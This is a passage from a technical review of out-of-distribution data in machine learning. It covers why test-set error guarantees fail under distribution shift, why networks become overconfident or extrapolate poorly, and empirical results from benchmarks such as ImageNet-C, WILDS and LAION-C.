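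More recent definitions still differ. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, published in November 2026, defines OOD data as any sample outside the in-distribution set, including both unknown classes and unfamiliar-looking members of known classes. It then grades samples as near or far by their distance from the training data in feature space. This again makes OOD a matter of degree, but the distances depend on the choice of features.

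Other work keeps the broad meaning of the term but also describes what changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers systems that learn by acting in an environment, uses OOD for any mismatch between the conditions that generated the training data and the conditions in use. It notes that the label alone does not identify the cause. A robot may start from a new position, receive its observations through a different sensor, move on a slippery floor or be rewarded for something new. Each of these changes needs a different fix, so the taxonomy has researchers record which one occurred. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* likewise argues that a detector should describe the kind of shift instead of returning only yes or no.

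*OODBench* applies the distinction between covariate and semantic shift to models that handle both images and text. The formulas extend easily to these models, but using them requires knowing which classes the training data contained, which is difficult when the data come from much of the web.

Hodge and colleagues start from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work, and treat OOD detection as recognizing when those conditions no longer hold. Engineers can write this boundary down and make someone responsible for it, but a condition such as "clear daylight" may include pictures unlike any in the training set.

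## Why performance guarantees stop at the training distribution

A test on held-out data can guarantee a network's error rate only for inputs from the same distribution as the test data. This limit is the theoretical reason for monitoring, although a network may still give the right answer on an input that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### The guarantee a test set gives

Suppose a finished network misclassifies 2% of 10,000 test images. Let Z_i be 1 if the network is wrong on image i and 0 if it is right. The observed error ε̂ is the average of the Z_i, and the true error ε is the probability of a mistake on a new draw. The observed error can be too low if the sample happened to be easy, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that. For any s > 0,

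$$P(\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon \ge t) \;\le\; e^{-snt}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n e^{s(\varepsilon - Z_i)}\Big] \;=\; e^{-snt} \prod_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(\varepsilon - Z_i)}\big] \;\le\; e^{-snt + ns^2/8}$$

The opening inequality is Markov's, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average. The equals sign is the step that needs independent draws, since only then is the average of a product equal to the product of the averages. The final inequality holds because each Z_i lies between 0 and 1 and has mean ε. Choosing s = 4t turns the right-hand side into e^(−2nt²). Setting that equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

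$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \hat\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true error is at most 3.2%. The formula does not include the network's size or design. It does depend on the distribution, because its derivation requires every Z_i to have mean ε, which is true only if the test images come from the distribution that ε refers to. If the test images are all clear daylight pictures, ε is the error rate on clear daylight pictures.

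Independence matters just as much. Suppose the 10,000 pictures show only five runways, and the network gets all the pictures of a given runway right or all of them wrong. The test then amounts to five independent draws, and the margin grows from 1.2 to 55 percentage points.

The formula also assumes that engineers finalized the network before looking at the test results. If they test 1,000 candidates on the same images and keep the best, they must replace ln(1/δ) with ln(1000/δ), and the margin becomes 2.2 points. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a model selected in advance needs no such correction, and applies the same inequality to a test set from a new distribution. Engineers can therefore recover a lost guarantee by collecting labelled examples from the new conditions and testing again, but only for conditions they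 have thought of and can sample.

Guarantees based on the training examples themselves are much weaker for neural networks, because they have to cover every function that training might have produced. One classical version uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way (three for straight lines in a plane). With a VC dimension of 10,000 and 50,000 training examples, the formula in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a margin of 163 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using error bounds in the hazard calculations for certification, but they acknowledge that the classical bounds fail for deep networks and that even the newer ones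 require training and test data to come from the same distribution.

### When the distribution changes

Let P be the distribution of inputs and labels during testing and Q the distribution in operation. The network f is wrong on some set A of input–label pairs, so its error is P(A) in testing and Q(A) in operation. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set. A is one such set, so

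$$\big|\,\mathrm{err}_Q(f) - \mathrm{err}_P(f)\,\big| \;=\; |Q(A) - P(A)| \;\le\; \sup_B |Q(B) - P(B)| \;=\; d_{TV}(P, Q)$$

With a true error of 2% and a distance of 0.3, the error in operation can be as high as 32%. This happens when foggy pictures replace 30% of the original pictures, all of which the network read correctly, and the network misreads every foggy one. If it reads every foggy picture correctly, the error stays at 2%, even though the distance is still 0.3.

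The total variation distance between two input distributions equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates of the best possible out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. For the normal distributions N(0,1) and N(2,1), both error rates are 16%, so the distance is 0.68. If a detector can separate the two kinds of input perfectly, the distance is 1, and the bound allows the network's error rate on the new inputs to be as high as 100%.

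This makes the bound useless for many harmless changes. If a new camera prints the date in the corner of every picture, a detector can tell its pictures from the old ones perfectly, so the distance between the two sets is 1, yet the date may not affect the network at all.

The distance is also hard to measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. A safety argument needs an upper limit on the distance, but a lower limit is easier to estimate. For example, *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) compares the error of several classifiers on real images with their error on about 5,000 generated ones, and uses the largest gap as an estimated lower limit.

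Conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels chosen to include the right one with a stated probability, has the same weakness. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the total variation distance also limits how far that probability can fall. At a distance of 0.3, a stated probability of 95% might fall to 65%.

A more useful limit is available if we know how much more common each kind of input can become. If no set of input–label pairs is more than five times as likely in operation as in testing, an error of 2% can grow to at most 10%. This kind of limit cannot cover new inputs whose original probability was zero, because any finite multiple of zero is still zero. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives a guarantee based on a similar quantity, but states that it does not cover most cases of practical interest, where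 the new distribution may include points that never occurred in training.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David and colleagues derived a bound that ignores differences such as the printed date when they cannot affect the classifier's errors. Their subject is domain adaptation, in which engineers train a classifier on one distribution, the source S, and use it on another, the target T. A spam filter trained on existing users' email and given to a new user is an example. Let H be the family of classifiers that training can choose from, with VC dimension d, and suppose engineers have m′ unlabelled inputs from each distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

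$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

The four terms on the right mean the following:

- ε_S(h) is the classifier's error on the source distribution, which a held-out test can estimate.
- d̂_HΔH, the divergence, measures how differently two classifiers from H can behave on the two samples. Half of it is the largest change, from one sample to the other, in how often some pair of them disagrees.
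- The square root allows for the limited number of unlabelled inputs. For a VC dimension of 100 and a million inputs from each distribution, it adds 22 percentage points at 95% confidence.
- λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. If h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong there too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the allowance for sampling.

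Engineers can estimate the divergence without target labels by training another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier is wrong on 16% of each sample, half the divergence is 0.68. If it makes no mistakes, half the divergence is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%.

When two distributions barely overlap, a flexible enough family of classifiers nearly always contains a pair that disagrees much more often on one distribution than on the other. The domain-adaptation survey illustrates this with two mixed samples that a linear classifier fails to distinguish but a nonlinear one separates fairly well. The more flexible family has the larger divergence on the same data. This loosens divergence-based error bounds for deep networks, which owe much of their accuracy to flexibility. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift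 via Disagreement Discrepancy*, describe these bounds as usually vacuous in practice and often intractable to compute.

The bound can still be useful when the distributions do not overlap. Ben-David and colleagues note that the divergence is large only if the classifiers in H can disagree in the regions where the distributions differ. If the corner of the picture cannot affect the output of any classifier in H, printing the date there does not increase the divergence.

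A small divergence alone does not guarantee low error on the target distribution, because the error also depends on λ. Calculating λ requires target labels, which engineers usually lack, so they have to assume that one classifier could do well on both distributions. If the new user counts as spam the newsletters that everyone else wants, λ may be large even when the two streams of email look identical.

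Related bounds replace λ with the difference between the labelling rules of the two distributions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this difference is undefined where the distributions don't overlap. If the training distribution contains no foggy pictures, it doesn't determine the label of a foggy picture, so the difference can take any value. They instead pair source inputs with nearby target inputs and compare the labels within each pair. Their bound is well defined without overlap, but it requires a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input, and estimating the bound requires labelled samples from both distributions.

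### No guarantee does not mean poor performance

All these bounds are upper limits on the error. When a bound rises to 100%, the theory no longer rules out very high error, but it does not imply that the error will be high.

Error bounds can be far higher than the actual error after a shift. Suppose a runway network has a true error of 2% on pictures drawn equally from 22 runways, with a similar error on each, and an airline then uses it at only one of them. That runway's share of the pictures rises from 1/22 to 1, so the total variation distance is 0.95 and the bound based on it allows an error of about 97%. A bound based on how much more common each picture becomes is tighter, at 22 times 2%, or 44%. The actual error should stay near 2%, because the network has already handled pictures like these. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023)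 describes the same problem with its own measure of shift, which would give a high score to a test set made up of one distinctive part of the training data, even though the network would probably do well on it.

The bounds are loose because they allow for the worst case, in which the new inputs and their labels are those that reduce the network's accuracy most. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the true labels are never chosen this way, because accuracy on new distributions would then be 0%, which does not happen in practice.

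One method bounds a network's error on target data by replacing the worst case with a milder assumption. It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the network on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled target data. The method assumes that the gap between target and source disagreement is no larger for the true labels than for the critic. Under this assumption, the network's target error is at most its source error plus the critic's gap, with an allowance for sampling error.

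The tests covered 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. For networks trained by ordinary methods, the true error was at or below the limit in 99% of cases when the critic used the network's final outputs, and in every case when it used the internal features. Four earlier methods, which aim for an accurate estimate rather than a safe limit, gave estimates at or above the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. But the safer limits were less accurate, differing from the true error by an average of 15 percentage points with the final outputs and 28 with the features, compared with 7 to 11 for the earlier methods.

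A useful limit on a network's error is possible outside the training distribution, but it depends on an assumption about the labels. Rosenfeld and Garg write that bounding the error without any assumptions is "fundamentally impossible". Their method also needs a sample of the new inputs, so it gives no guarantee for the first foggy picture a camera takes.

### Why errors are still likely to rise

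The way networks are trained gives a reason to expect more errors on unfamiliar inputs, and therefore to monitor for such inputs. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* that standard training minimizes the average loss over the training examples. Any feature that lowers this average is useful to the network, even if it is unrelated to the task.

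Suppose that in a set of cat and dog photographs, nearly all the dogs are outdoors and nearly all the cats are indoors, so the background matches the animal in 98% of cases. A network that classifies images only by their background will be wrong on 2% of the training images and about 2% of the held-out images, because the same pattern holds in both. If half the dogs and half the cats are indoors in a new collection, its error will be 50%.

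Geirhos and colleagues (2020) named such features shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Kang and colleagues may have found an example in a network they trained to estimate people's ages from photographs. Its estimates went up when they added speckled noise to the pictures. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, which works on clean photographs but not on noisy ones.

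Errors can also rise because different solutions can fit the training data equally well. If every dog in the training set is outdoors and every cat indoors, a network that recognizes the animal and one that recognizes the background both fit the data perfectly. They give opposite answers for a dog on a sofa, and no one can tell which network is right using more data from the same distribution. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Even the random starting weights may determine which solution training finds.

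When two networks classify an input differently, at most one of them is right. If they disagree on 20% of a new set of pictures, their average error on that set is therefore at least 10%, even if both scored perfectly on the held-out test. Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate this with circles and squares that a straight line separates. Several lines fit the labelled shapes equally well but divide a separate group of unlabelled shapes differently. A classifier that is perfect on the labelled group can get half of the unlabelled group right, or none of it, depending on which line matches the true labels.

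Neither mechanism makes a fall in performance certain. A change in the inputs that leaves the shortcut intact does not cause one, and solutions that would differ on some inputs may agree on the ones that occur. Only measurement can show how large the fall usually is (see "How much performance falls away from the training data").

### Why the failure can be silent

A conventional program often stops with an error message when it receives data it cannot handle. A neural network is a formula that produces an output for any input of the right size. A classifier's raw outputs f_1, …, f_K, one per class, go through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

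$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

A classifier gives each possible class a score, and the largest of these is the confidence score. The two scores of a cat-and-dog network add up to 100% even when the input is a picture of an aeroplane. Training pushes the scores towards the right values only on the training examples. In operation there is also no correct label to compare the answer with, so the system does not detect its mistakes.

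A network that relies on a shortcut can be wrong without being any less confident. If it identifies cats by their indoor backgrounds, it may label a dog on a sofa "cat" as confidently as it would a real cat, because the background is typical of an indoor picture.

### Very high confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of a common type of network approaches 100% far from the training data. These networks are built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. While the same units are active, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one such function in each.

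Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region after leaving it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. With two classes, the difference between the raw outputs in that last region has the form aα + b, and the confidence in class 1 is

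$$p_1(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\alpha + b)}}$$

If a = 0.5 and b = 0, the confidence is 62% at α = 1, 88% at α = 4, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. If a is negative, the confidence in class 2 grows in the same way. The confidence stays constant only if a = 0, and Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that this would hold throughout the outer regions of a normally trained network. The confidence can grow even if no training example lies near the line, so the growth comes from the form of the function, not from evidence about the input.

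Dividing the raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the effect. With a constant of 10, the confidence reaches 99.3% at α = 100 instead of α = 10. Hein and colleagues also prove that a different architecture, the radial basis function network, gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all the training points, because its outputs depend on the distances to those points.

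Pixel values have a fixed range, so α cannot grow without limit and the theorem does not directly apply to photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore tested ordinary networks on images of random noise, multiplying each image until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

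Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already found such cases among valid images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015). They used search methods to produce pictures that people cannot recognize but networks classify with high confidence. Both results show that networks can be confident about meaningless inputs, but not that a camera will often record such inputs.

Overconfidence is less extreme on unmodified images from other datasets. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 76% on the new classes in CIFAR-100. The last two figures are still far too high, because none of the labels the network could choose was correct for those images.

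Training the network to be unsure about noise only partly helped. Its average confidence on noise dropped from 82% to 10%, the lowest value possible with ten classes, but its average confidence on CIFAR-100 stayed at 76%. The theorem still applied to the retrained network, which became 99.9% confident at a median factor of 45.

### Later work on extrapolation

Straight-line behaviour also affects a network's answers. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that large fully connected ReLU networks trained by gradient descent become linear along any direction from the origin, and concludes that they extrapolate poorly in most nonlinear tasks. For example, a network might fit y = x² well up to x = 1 and then continue in a straight line with slope 2. It would return 5 instead of 9 at x = 3, and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. The same network might extrapolate well if the true relationship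 were linear.

Kang and colleagues found that a network's outputs tend towards a constant as images or texts differ more from the training data. This constant is often close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes. They therefore question the common belief that networks are erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

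They observed this on eight datasets, with three training objectives, in convolutional networks and transformers. Their explanation is that the later layers respond most strongly to patterns found in the training data, so an unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal there and the output depends mostly on the network's fixed constants, called biases. When they removed the signal from a late layer, the output was close to the input-free answer.

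This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns inputs that grow without limit. In a photograph with bounded pixel values, the signal can fade as the content becomes less familiar. Whether it fades or grows depends on the input. Kang and colleagues found that images altered to fool a digit classifier produced a stronger signal than normal ones and moved its outputs away from the constant. Blurring the face photographs moved the age network's outputs towards its constant, while speckled noise moved them away.

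These results are averages over whole datasets, so the network may still give a confident answer on a particular unfamiliar input. The Amazon review data included only reviews that the network had misclassified, which probably makes the drop in confidence look larger than it would be for all unfamiliar reviews.

When a network falls back to a constant prediction that ignores its input, the system still has to act on that prediction. Kang and colleagues trained two networks for a task that gives 1 point for a correct label, deducts 4 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. The first network predicted the points for each option. With ten equally common classes, its constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often as the images became noisier. The second, an ordinary classifier, became less certain on the same images but never abstained, because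 abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

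## How much performance falls away from the training data

Arguments for monitoring rest on the assumption that networks do worse on data unlike their training data. Tamang and colleagues write without qualification that a model trained in the usual way "will perform poorly" when the test distribution differs. But in experiments, accuracy sometimes collapses and sometimes hardly changes. Unfamiliarity is not always the cause of a drop, because the new inputs may also be harder.

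### Damaged photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark of ImageNet test photographs corrupted in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions change the images but not their labels, so this is covariate shift. The tested networks were trained only on clean photographs.

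Their main measure is easy to misread. For a corruption c, they add up the error rates E of a network f at the five severities s, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7%, meaning it made about three quarters as many errors on damaged photographs as AlexNet. A companion measure subtracts each network's error on clean photographs first, to compare how much the damage raised the error. ResNet-50 scored 105% on this measure, meaning the damage raised its error slightly more than it raised AlexNet's.

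ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of clean photographs, and AlexNet misclassified 43.5%. The four figures imply that ResNet-50 misclassified very roughly 60% of the damaged photographs, about two and a half times its error rate on clean ones.

The drop in performance also depended on the network's design. DenseNet-121 had a higher error rate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6%) but a lower mean corruption error (73.4%). Corruption raised the error rate of ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, only 80% as much as it raised AlexNet's. All these networks had trained on the same clean photographs, so the distance between training and test data was the same for each.

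It is unclear how much of the drop in performance comes from unfamiliarity. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their image corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", and the most corrupted photographs may no longer contain enough information for anyone to name the object. A network trained on thousands of such pictures would still get many of them wrong.

### New photographs collected in the same way

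Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could to avoid any shift. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid annotators nearly the same instructions. Every network they tested was still less accurate on the new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

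| Network and test | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Points lost | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (no deep learning) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |

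The last two columns rank the CIFAR-10 networks in opposite orders. The best network lost the fewest points, so it is the most robust by that measure, but its errors nearly tripled. The increase in errors may matter more to a safety engineer who has planned for a certain number of them.

Chance cannot explain the falls, since random variation in test sets of this size is about one point either way. Overuse of the original test sets also seems an unlikely explanation. Researchers had tuned networks against them for almost ten years and might have been fitting the particular images. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most on fresh images, but they tended to lose less than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images differed from the old ones in some way that made them slightly harder.

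They traced much of the ImageNet fall to how they had used the annotators' choices. Each annotator saw a grid of photographs and selected those that showed a given class. The share of annotators who selected a photograph is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new test set from the same pool, all with correct labels:

| Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
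|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original test set had an average frequency of 0.71, so the 0.73 version seemed the fairest match. But each photograph's frequency was estimated from only about ten annotators, and selecting on such a noisy score tends to favour photographs that scored too high by luck. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias. Of the original fall of 11.7 points, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points remained unexplained.

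On ImageNet, then, most of the apparent failure to generalize came from photographs that people also selected less readily. The new CIFAR-10 images, however, may have been harder only for the networks, since people did about as well on them as on the old ones, even on the images that were hardest for networks. In both cases the difference between the test sets was too subtle for the people who built them to see in advance, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs probably would not have flagged it.

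### Shifts that arise in use

*WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets in which the shift comes from a real application, such as a hospital that buys software trained on other hospitals' slides. For six of them, networks trained in the ordinary way scored as follows:

| Task | What changes | Measure | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue | hospital | accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
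| Naming animals in photographs | camera site | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding heads of wheat | country | accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | year | accuracy in worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing program code | codebase | accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Spotting toxic comments | share of each group | accuracy | 92.2% (average) | 56.0% (worst group) |

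Macro F1 averages a score over all species, so that rare animals count as much as common ones.

The "without the shift" column is the hard part to measure. Wheat grows more densely in some countries than in others, and dense wheat is harder to count. If the new countries have dense wheat, a network will do worse there whether or not it has trained on pictures from them. The benchmark therefore includes a second network, trained on a mixture that included the new countries, and compares how both networks perform on those countries. The gap of 13.7 points measures how much performance the first network loses because it hasn't trained on that kind of picture.

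They made the same comparison for the satellite images. For the tumour data, the two figures come from different hospitals, so some of the 23-point gap may be due to harder slides. The figures for the animal and code datasets also come from different test data, but the hundreds of camera sites and thousands of codebases were divided at random, so neither test set should be much harder than the other.

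The groups in the comments dataset are comments that mention, for example, Muslims, women or Black people, and every group also occurs in the training data. The network has learned to associate some of these mentions with toxicity, and is wrong far more often on those comments. Performance falls more on this dataset than on any of the other nine, but an OOD detector has no basis for rejecting the comments because they are similar to the training data.

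These figures show that large drops in performance occur in practice, but they can't be used to estimate how common such drops are, because the researchers chose datasets with large drops and left out others that had real shifts but no large drop.

### Accuracy on familiar data as a guide

The theoretical bounds only limit how far accuracy can fall, but in practice the actual drop is often quite predictable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a line once both axes were rescaled.

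A simple model from Recht and colleagues shows how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ and every network a skill s, and the network is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose also that the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The network is then right whenever a standard random number plus τ is at most s. That sum follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so

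$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides shows that a network's rescaled accuracy is a linear function of s. Since s is the same for both test sets, each network's rescaled accuracy on one set is a linear function of its rescaled accuracy on the other. If the sets differ only in average difficulty, the shift subtracts the same constant from every network's rescaled accuracy.

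This model fits the re-collected CIFAR-10 surprisingly well. Subtracting 0.446 turns 98.4% into 95.5%, 93.0% into 84.8% and 85.6% into 73.1%, all within 0.1 points of the CIFAR-10 rows in the earlier table. In this model, good networks lose fewer points because few images are near the limit of their ability, so a small rise in difficulty pushes few images past it. Recht and colleagues warn that the model is an illustration and may not be the true explanation.

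Miller and colleagues report the quality of each fit as R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. R² was 0.996 for the re-collected ImageNet, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with added fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the size of the network, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it, so the most reliable way to improve performance on the new data in these shifts was to improve it on the original data.

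The exceptions matter more for safety. On the tumour slides from WILDS, models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals in their training data had anywhere from 50% to 95% at a new one. Half the slides contain tumours, so 50% is no better than random guessing. A buyer who saw only the results from the training hospitals could not tell which models would fail at the new one.

The fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with ordinary random noise, with an R² of 0.44. Such noise varies equally in every direction, whereas photographs vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and little in others. When Miller and colleagues added noise that varied in the same directions as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Whether the fall in performance was predictable therefore depended on the kind of noise, although both kinds make images unlike the training data.

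Extra training data can change the line. On the animal photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on those photographs. Miller and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet had made the networks better at handling many camera angles. The line did not change for the satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

### Unfamiliar inputs that cause little trouble

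Researchers often create OOD tests by removing a category from the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such tests are as hard as they look, using models that predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when its elements combine. In one test, a model trains on a database's magnesium-free materials and then predicts the formation energies of those that contain magnesium. The researchers ran more than 700 such tests on three databases, each time leaving out an element, a row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal symmetry.

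The models did well on most of the tests, as measured by R², which compares a model's predictions with the true energies. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse. On ordinary held-out data from one database, ALIGNN, a graph neural network that represents a crystal as atoms joined by bonds, scored 0.996. With one element missing from training, it still scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, compared with 68% for boosted decision trees, a much simpler method. With one type of crystal symmetry missing, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in every test.

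The main failures were on compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, with R² below zero for hydrogen and fluorine. But the errors were partly systematic. ALIGNN overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, yet its predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, and 0.9 for oxygen compounds. Whether this counts as failure depends on the task, since a chemist who only wants to rank candidate materials could still use those predictions.

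To explain the difference, Li, Rubungo and colleagues distinguish two senses of OOD. A test set is statistically OOD if any attribute, such as the elements present, has a different distribution from the training set. It is representationally OOD if its points fall outside the region the training data cover in the model's numerical description of materials. All 700 tests are statistically OOD, but most are not representationally OOD.

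They drew the region by compressing each model's description of the materials to two dimensions and smoothing the training points into a density map. A test material counted as outside if the density at its position was below 0.001. When magnesium was left out of training, 76% of the magnesium compounds still fell inside the region. When oxygen was left out, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside. ALIGNN's R² was close to 0 on those compounds and above 0.9 on the few oxygen compounds that fell inside.

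In one test, models trained on materials with up to four elements had to predict the energies of materials with five or more. 92% of the test materials fell inside the region covered by the training data, and ALIGNN's average error on them was lower than on ordinary held-out data. The test had looked especially demanding, and earlier work had presented success on it as an emergent ability of large networks.

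This is the best support in these studies for the claim that distance from the training data, properly measured, predicts failure, but it has two weaknesses. First, the neural networks' map comes from the same model whose errors it is meant to explain, so a compound may land far from the others because the model handles it badly. The boosted trees partly avoid this problem because their descriptions of materials are fixed in advance, and these descriptions still place 93% of materials with fifth-row elements inside the region when that row is missing from training. Second, a monitor needs to predict the error on each material, and density is only a loose guide to that, though it tracks the average error.

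The region also depends on how a model's inputs are represented, so the same compound can fall inside it for one model and outside it for another trained on the same materials. ALIGNN and the decision trees receive each element as a set of properties, such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table. This places magnesium among elements in the training data even when magnesium itself is missing. LLM-Prop, a language-model method, receives a written description in which "Mg" is only a symbol. It did well on ordinary held-out data but was the worst model on most tests where an element was missing from the training data.

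More training data helped only within the region that the data covered. When Li, Rubungo and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to a million materials, none containing hydrogen, the error on hydrogen compounds grew about fivefold. The additional examples strengthened a bias that suited every other element.

### Models trained on the web

The runway network's engineers know which pictures they used for training, but many current image models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures collected automatically from web pages, and nobody has looked through them all. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed photographs. ImageNet-C is therefore no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on this collection, and recent models' scores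 on it have levelled off.

A benchmark designed to be harder than ImageNet-C uses six distortions chosen as too artificial to occur often on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. In tests, 58 image models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, sorted the distorted images into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". Accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied more between models. Among nine models trained on the same web collection, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other OOD benchmarks.

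They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, showing each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or outperformed the best of them. Six years earlier, in 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich had called classifiers "decidedly subhuman" on damaged photographs.

LAION-C is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity causes errors. Li, Klein and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard network would do no better than chance. They also count low accuracy as one sign that the pictures are far from the training data, so using these pictures to show that accuracy falls with distance is circular. Their evidence of distance that doesn't depend on accuracy is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of image features, which was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

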